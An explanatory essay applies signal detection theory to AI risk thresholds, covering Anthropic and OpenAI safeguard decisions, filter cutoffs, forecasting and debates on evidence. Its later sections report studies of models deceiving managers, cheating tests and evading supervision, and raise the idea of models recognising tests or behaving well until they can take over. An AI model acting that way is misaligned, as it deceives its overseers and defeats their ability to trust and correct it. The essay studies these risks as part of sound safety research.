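The first company treats a needless safeguard as nine times as bad as a missing one, and the second does the reverse. They disagree on 52% of models. As with Lena and Stefan, better tests would reduce the disagreement, so the default matters most when the tests are poor.

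### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic chose the lenient default in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2025, it explained that a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached certain capability thresholds, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below them". One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards for that threshold are called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

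According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold not to need the ASL-3 safeguards, and Claude Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. It kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed that they were unnecessary.

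Anthropic also had reasons besides the tests. After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, it had already decided to protect its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established the need, partly to practice using the safeguards before it had to rely on them. That practice makes a false alarm less wasteful. The filters also needed only a moderate amount of extra computing and at first covered only biological weapons.

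OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model as having "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could give such help, but treated it as High as a precaution.

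The test results were mixed. On questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than the other models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI for biological risks, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven experts who tried the agent thought that it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills. They also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

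OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, so recent improvements that might each look minor could together carry a model across. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before it, since a company that did so could pass any threshold without ever seeing a large change. The following month, OpenAI gave the same explanation for treating gpt-5-thinking as High.

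OpenAI classified its agent as High as a precaution, saying it could not establish that the agent could meaningfully help novices. Fortune (2025) mistakenly reported that the classification meant the agent could. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), described the decision correctly and praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

An alarm from a judge with a lenient criterion is weaker evidence of danger. In the example of the two companies, a model that gets safeguards under the strict default has a 96% chance of being dangerous. Under the lenient default, the chance is 65%.

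### Cutoffs inside the safeguards

The safeguards include more alarm lines. OpenAI's first filter picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower AI monitor, which checks whether an answer would be dangerous. OpenAI set the first filter's cutoff to catch at least 95% of biology content. In tests it caught 96%, and 26% of what it flagged was not about biology. These false alarms do little harm, because they only lead to a second check.

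A false alarm from the second monitor can keep a legitimate user from getting an answer. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous conversations, and that the product would sometimes refuse safe requests.

### When the tests cannot settle it

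By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to argue that the risk was high, and Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company had also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

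Anthropic continued to take precautions, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. A lenient criterion makes this likely, because an alarm alone is then weak evidence of danger.

Similar doubts arose over a threshold for AI that can automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it judged the model to be below the threshold.

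That month Anthropic also rewrote its policy. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer whose model passes a threshold should make a "strong argument" that it will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the lenient default does. But it is now a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following it unilaterally. For its own models that could help amateurs with known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3.

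Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Like Bostrom's worry about work moving to less careful countries, this means danger must be more probable to justify a pause. Anthropic does promise to delay if it has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it can't make the strong argument, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Its threshold for delaying therefore depends partly on what its competitors can do.

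*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that honesty about these constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra filters, and to a small group of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports judgements on two thresholds.

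The lower threshold concerns help for amateurs with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had passed this threshold, and treated the model as if it had. The higher threshold concerns new weapons, and a model passes if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that the model had not passed it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

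The strongest evidence on the other side came from an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. With only six teams, luck or the skill of the AI experts could explain part of the result. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weakness at thinking of new approaches and recovering from serious mistakes.

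If Anthropic had applied the "unless danger is ruled out" default to the higher threshold, the same evidence might well have put the model above it. The company classified the model as below the threshold but still added filters that restrict advanced biology research. Its policy sets out a similar measure for models above the threshold, so the classification affected users less than it might seem. Anthropic also acknowledged that a determined state could have a significant chance of stealing the model.

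Anthropic had revised the definition of the higher threshold two weeks before the release, saying the new one would better match the danger it had in mind. The revision changes what counts as a signal but does not move the criterion. Even if the new definition is better, it makes the judgement on Mythos 5 harder to compare with those on earlier models.

Anthropic set an extremely lenient line for blocking individual questions. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because people with harmful aims can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The filter's d′ was low, and Anthropic responded as Lena would if her instruments stopped working, by sounding the alarm almost every time. Anthropic made false alarms less disruptive by sending blocked questions in its apps to an older model, and planned to make the filters more precise after the launch.

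In September 2026 Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had the lower-level capability, rather than only treating it as if it did. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher threshold, and kept the same biological safeguards. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher thresholds.

### One test, several cutoffs

Companies and researchers also choose cutoffs when they turn test scores into headline figures. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (April 2026), Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues tested 11 models on 1,052 invented scenarios that might tempt a model to deceive people, cheat on a test or evade supervision. In one, the model advises someone who needs three managers to approve a risky product launch. Another AI model checked each response and the reasoning behind it against a list of warning signs, such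 as a plan to tell the managers different things about the risk. The score is the share of listed warning signs present, with the more serious ones counting for more. The researchers flagged responses that scored above 0.3 and also reported results at other cutoffs.

| Model | Flagged at 0.1 | Flagged at 0.3 | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-5 | 48.2% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| glm-4.7 | 89.6% | 70.5% | 51.3% |
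| Qwen3-235B | 87.4% | 72.7% | 49.7% |

Depending on the cutoff, the same responses from glm-5 could support a report that the model misbehaves about half the time or hardly ever. The ranking of the 11 models was much more stable, with a rank correlation above 0.95 between any two cutoffs. Kumarage and colleagues state that Qwen3-235B had the highest rate at every cutoff, but in their figures glm-4.7 was slightly higher at 0.1 and 0.5.

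Although the models' ranking was stable, the size of the difference between them depended on the cutoff. Qwen3-235B's rate was 1.8 times glm-5's at a cutoff of 0.1, 5 times at 0.3 and 17 times at 0.5. The flagged share also fell smoothly as the cutoff rose, so there was no natural gap between safe and unsafe behaviour where the line could go. Kumarage and colleagues conclude that the choice of cutoff is "inherently normative", meaning that it depends on values, and recommend looking at several cutoffs before making a high-stakes decision.

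The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. By the published definition, a response can score above 0.1 only if it shows at least one warning sign, yet the paper also reports that glm-5 showed at least one in just 25.8% of scenarios. The two figures may come from different checklists, since the paper used separate ones for the response and the reasoning.

We can't calculate d′ from the flagged rates, because nobody knows which responses were really deceptive. A lower rate may not mean a safer model. The rate fell from 70.5% for glm-4.7 to 14.5% for its successor, glm-5, but Kumarage and colleagues can't tell whether glm-5 behaves better or is better at recognising tests. If it is recognising tests, its safe-looking responses are weaker evidence of safety, and lowering the cutoff would not fix that.

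### The evidence dilemma

Governments also have to choose a default, and companies control most of the tests. More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its second edition, published in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

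These are the consequences of a false alarm and a miss. Waiting for more evidence helps an AI developer less than it helps a doctor who orders a test, because evidence about AI can be out of date by the time it arrives, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial.

The dispute over how much evidence a law needs became prominent in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other researchers also called for AI policy grounded in scientific evidence in a 2024 proposal and a 2025 article in *Science*.

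Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised this approach in a 2025 paper, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for more proof to delay regulation, and that a high standard of evidence favours action on harms that are easy to measure over harms that are new or hard to study. AI companies also control much of the evidence.

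The tobacco comparison supports only part of their case. Scientists had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, so cigarette companies were asking for an extremely strict criterion. The evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is much weaker, so someone can reasonably ask for more. The point about who controls the evidence is stronger, because if companies decide which tests to run and publish, a government can conclude less from a lack of evidence of danger.

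Despite their disagreement, both sides want policy to help produce evidence. Casper and colleagues want rules that do this, such as model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Bommasani and colleagues want policy to speed this up.

Rules of this kind are easier to justify than a pause because they do less harm if they turn out to be needless. Ruth, who thinks a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a needless pause, would support a pause if the probability of catastrophe were above 1%. If she also thinks a needless reporting rule is a hundredth as bad as a needless pause, she should support the rule above 0.2%, even if the rule has only a 5% chance of preventing the catastrophe.

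California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the European Union has a code of practice with similar requirements. Under all three, the companies still propose their own thresholds.

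## Does the theory fit a danger that has never occurred?

Tanner and Swets's observers looked for spots of light over many trials, and the experimenters knew each time whether a light had appeared. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, because none has ever happened, and one that killed everyone could happen only once.

### A record with no trials

We have no case in which the danger was real, so we can't calculate a hit rate or d′. We therefore can't say whether the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration are better than the sceptics at telling dangerous AI from safe AI. Waiting will not help much, because survival would be weak evidence and extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.1%. Survival has a probability of 90% on the first forecast and 99.9% on the second, so it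 would favour the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11.

This is a sound objection to measuring skill, but the rule for acting does not depend on repetition. A patient may decide on a risky operation only once, and p* comes from the harms and benefits of that one choice. Tanner and Swets did have repeated decisions in mind, and no later decision could make up for extinction. But economists justify the rule for single choices by proving that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Someone who rejects those conditions needs another rule.

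Forecasters can still build a record on nearer questions and use it as a substitute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. It describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who compared forecasts of AI test scores with the results from 2021 to 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress, and superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated it most. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, while the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

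A larger test came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast dangers to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic about AI than the superforecasters, and that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

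| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on these four, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated green technology, for instance, and the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters beat a simple algorithm that extended existing trends.

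The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants had given higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. We therefore cannot use the forecasting record to decide which camp to believe about extinction.

This is a weak test, since it covers 38 questions over about three years and most of them were not about AI. The four AI results do suggest that superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, and people who expect faster progress tend to estimate a higher risk. But someone can underestimate test scores and still be right that people will keep control of AI. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

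### Probabilities without a method

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but nothing in the past is enough like extinction by AI. The second is to use a model, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids. Physics links those to the thousands of small ones that people have observed, but nobody has such a model of technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, and in the 2022 tournament the middle half of the experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

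Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not make these numbers credible. Correctly predicting many elections gives us no reason to believe a forecaster who then predicts that aliens will land within a year. Scoring rules are also poor at catching people who exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows and reports the true probability, and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts.

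The hundred million is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and partly because only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about such rare events, about 1,000 would be enough. A simpler check works too. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none occurs. So we can catch people who exaggerate the chances of rare events in general. But there are not 300 disasters that resemble a loss of control over AI, so the first part of the objection still stands.

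Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these estimates, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. That sets a threshold of almost zero for policies that would help anyway and a very high one for policies that restrict development. They defend the high threshold by arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. This is a judgment about how bad a false alarm is, and it does not follow from the unreliability of the estimates. As a reader of the essay pointed out, uncertainty is also a reason to ask whether a policy is good enough if the risk turns out to be high.

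Rough probabilities can still settle some decisions. The estimates from that middle half of experts are all above Ruth's 0.2% threshold for a reporting rule and below Owen's 20% threshold for a pause, so she would support the rule and he would not support the pause. The estimates are too rough only for thresholds inside their range, such as Ruth's 1% threshold for a pause.

Someone who is unsure which estimate to believe can average them, weighting each by their confidence in it. Equal confidence in 0.1% and 10% gives an overall probability of about 5%, while 99 times as much confidence in 0.1% as in 10% gives about 0.2%. For someone with Ruth's threshold, only the first average justifies a pause. But the weights are themselves a judgement, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to them.

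The statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case risk. Under this rule, anyone who thinks a pause is safe should pause, however unlikely a catastrophe is. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that the rule treats nature as an opponent trying to hurt us. He allowed that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when (Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*).

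### Answers that may not be beliefs

The people who give these numbers may also not believe them. A reader replied under Bensinger's essay that most of the machine learning researchers he thought too calm have no belief about extinction that a probability would describe. According to the reader, they give little weight to abstract arguments without direct evidence, so they don't consider extinction at all. They give a number when surveyed but don't use it to make decisions.

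The reader thinks the threshold explanation fits a different case, the advice on masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many experts said there was no good evidence that masks worked and did not recommend them. They had considered that masks might help, so we can fairly say they demanded too much evidence before recommending something cheap.

If the reader is right, one side in some disagreements about AI has never formed a probability, so the dispute is not about probability or threshold. Telling a researcher on that side that 10% is above any sensible threshold will not work. It would be better to discuss whether theoretical arguments can count as evidence.

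We can check whether a stated probability is a real belief by asking for it in different words, or by seeing whether it changes with new evidence and predicts what the person does. Jeffrey suggests looking at the odds at which someone will bet, but he compares this method to a mercury thermometer, which is reliable only within a certain range. Bets on extinction are far outside the range in which betting odds are reliable, because nobody could collect the winnings.

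Listeners can misunderstand even a sincere estimate. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her probability of doom was only 15%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, her remark bewildered experts.

### Values inside the evidence

Separating probability from threshold assumes that people can estimate the probability without consulting their values, which some philosophers deny. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure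 the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys, and the doctor should demand more certainty. A single verdict of safe or unsafe may be wrong for one of them, but if the laboratory reports a probability, each can apply their own threshold.

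Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his view had great, perhaps fatal, difficulties. For example, it requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, and it does not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving them a probability.

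The philosopher Heather Douglas applied the argument to the earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She describes a study in which toxicologists fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides three times. At the middle dose, they found tumours in 20 of 50 rats in 1978, 27 in 1980 and 9 in 1990. Seven experts did the 1990 reading at the paper industry's request, settling disagreements by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

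Dioxin looks safer when a pathologist calls doubtful slides harmless than when a pathologist calls them cancerous. Either choice sets a criterion, which affects every later estimate of the risk from dioxin, though the people making those estimates can't see it. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because rats on the higher doses had visible liver damage that could have revealed the dose.

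Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that the pathologists can't always report their uncertainty instead, because scientists often can't say how much an early choice affected the final result. For example, studies that rely on death certificates contain errors of unknown size for rare diseases. Like Rudner, she adds that an estimate of uncertainty can also be wrong, so scientists must still decide whether it is good enough.

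Detection theory offers a partial remedy. If pathologists rated each slide on a five-point scale, readers could apply their own cut-offs and see how much the result changed, as Kumarage and colleagues did with AI behaviour. The ratings would still involve judgement, but the result would depend much less on a single unstated cut-off.

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration about AI differed by a factor of about 200 in odds. Hidden values could produce a gap that large through five choices that all leaned the same way, if each made a difference of a factor of three, as between the readings of the slides. But choices that scientists made before publishing would affect both groups, because both could read the same studies. Only choices the groups made themselves, such as how far to trust a theoretical argument, could separate them.

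Philosophers are still divided. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* argues that Rudner's argument needed repair but that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgements, while Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* defends Jeffrey. Experiments suggest that the severity of an event affects how likely people say it is. Harris, Corner and Hahn's *Estimating the probability of negative events* (2009) found that people judged a controllable event more likely when its outcome was very bad. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues' *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024) found that weather forecasters in some Southeast Asian countries gave higher likelihood warnings for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated probability.

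These arguments blur the split but don't remove it. Even if a fear of missing danger has raised someone's estimate from 3% to 5%, it is still useful to know that they would act at 1%.

### Alarms in stages

The basic theory has one alarm and one moment to sound it. Jeffrey illustrates all-or-nothing choices with a skater who is 80% sure that the ice on a lake will hold, and who can't arrange to fall in only partway if it breaks. But the skater can tap the ice with a stick first or stay near the shore.

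Governments can also respond to AI in steps, with reporting rules, compulsory tests, limits on certain uses and finally a pause. The theory easily accommodates this, because an observer who answers on a five-point scale already has four criteria. Having several measures to choose from also makes disagreements less stark, because a small difference in probability estimates that could put two people on opposite sides of a decision to pause may only lead one of them to want slightly stricter rules.

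Time makes a bigger difference. Suppose a government thinks a missed catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a needless pause, so its p* is 1%. It can pause now, or wait a year and pause only if a certain warning sign appears. The sign appears in 90% of dangerous worlds and 10% of safe ones. A pause always prevents the catastrophe if it comes in time, but in a dangerous world there is a chance q that a pause after a year will come too late.

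If the world is dangerous, waiting succeeds only if there is still time and the sign appears, so it fails with probability m = 1 − 0.9(1 − q). If the world is safe, waiting avoids a needless pause 90% of the time. Pausing now is therefore better when:

p × 99 × m > (1 − p) × 0.9

The table gives the lowest probability at which the government should pause immediately. The second column uses this sign, and the third uses a weaker one that appears in 70% of dangerous worlds and 30% of safe ones.

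| Chance that a year's wait is too late | Good warning sign | Weak warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The option of waiting raises the threshold for pausing now, by up to eight times in this example. The increase is smaller if the sign is unreliable or the delay could be fatal, and with a useless sign the threshold would return to 1%.

Hana, who estimates the risk at 3% and would act at 1%, should wait if she expects a clear warning sign and has at least a 90% chance that pausing later would still be in time. If she expects only a weak sign, she should pause now, even if a pause a year later would certainly be in time. So two people can agree about the probability and the payoffs and still disagree about pausing today, because only one of them expects a clear warning in time. Yudkowsky, for example, does not expect such a warning.

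Acting early can also close off options, as Bostrom warns, and counting that harm would raise every figure in the table.

### What is left for sensitivity?

The rule for a single decision compares a probability with p*, and d′ appears in neither. A person who already has a probability and must decide today can therefore use the threshold without the rest of signal detection theory. Ordinary decision theory leads to the same rule.

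The probability of danger depends on a starting estimate and the evidence, and d′ determines how far the evidence is likely to move it. Suppose someone starts at 1% and would act at 10%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. If the available signs of danger have a d′ of 2 and the two curves have equal width, evidence at least that strong appears in 42% of dangerous worlds and 1.4% of safe ones. If d′ is 0.5, it appears in fewer than one in 300,000 dangerous worlds. In that case, even an open-minded person with a reasonable threshold would almost certainly never act, even if AI were heading for catastrophe.

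When d′ is that low, people who start far apart will stay far apart, however honestly they look at the evidence. This may be part of why eight weeks of argument changed so little in the adversarial collaboration.

Sensitivity also determines how reassuring it is when nothing goes wrong. In the example of the government that waits, a year without the good warning sign divides the odds of danger by 9, while a year without the weak one divides them by only 2.3. A sceptic who points out that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe has to explain how likely we would be to see smaller disasters first if AI were dangerous. A quiet year is very little evidence of safety if a dangerous AI would behave well until it could take over, but much stronger evidence if dangerous systems usually fail in obvious ways first.

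Only a better test reduces both kinds of error. In Douglas's example, a better test usually means using more animals, and a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million. AI researchers can at least measure the d′ of a safety test on a small scale, by training some models to misbehave in secret and checking whether the test distinguishes them from ordinary ones. The result might not apply to models that had learned to hide their intentions on their own, and nobody would know beforehand which models those were.
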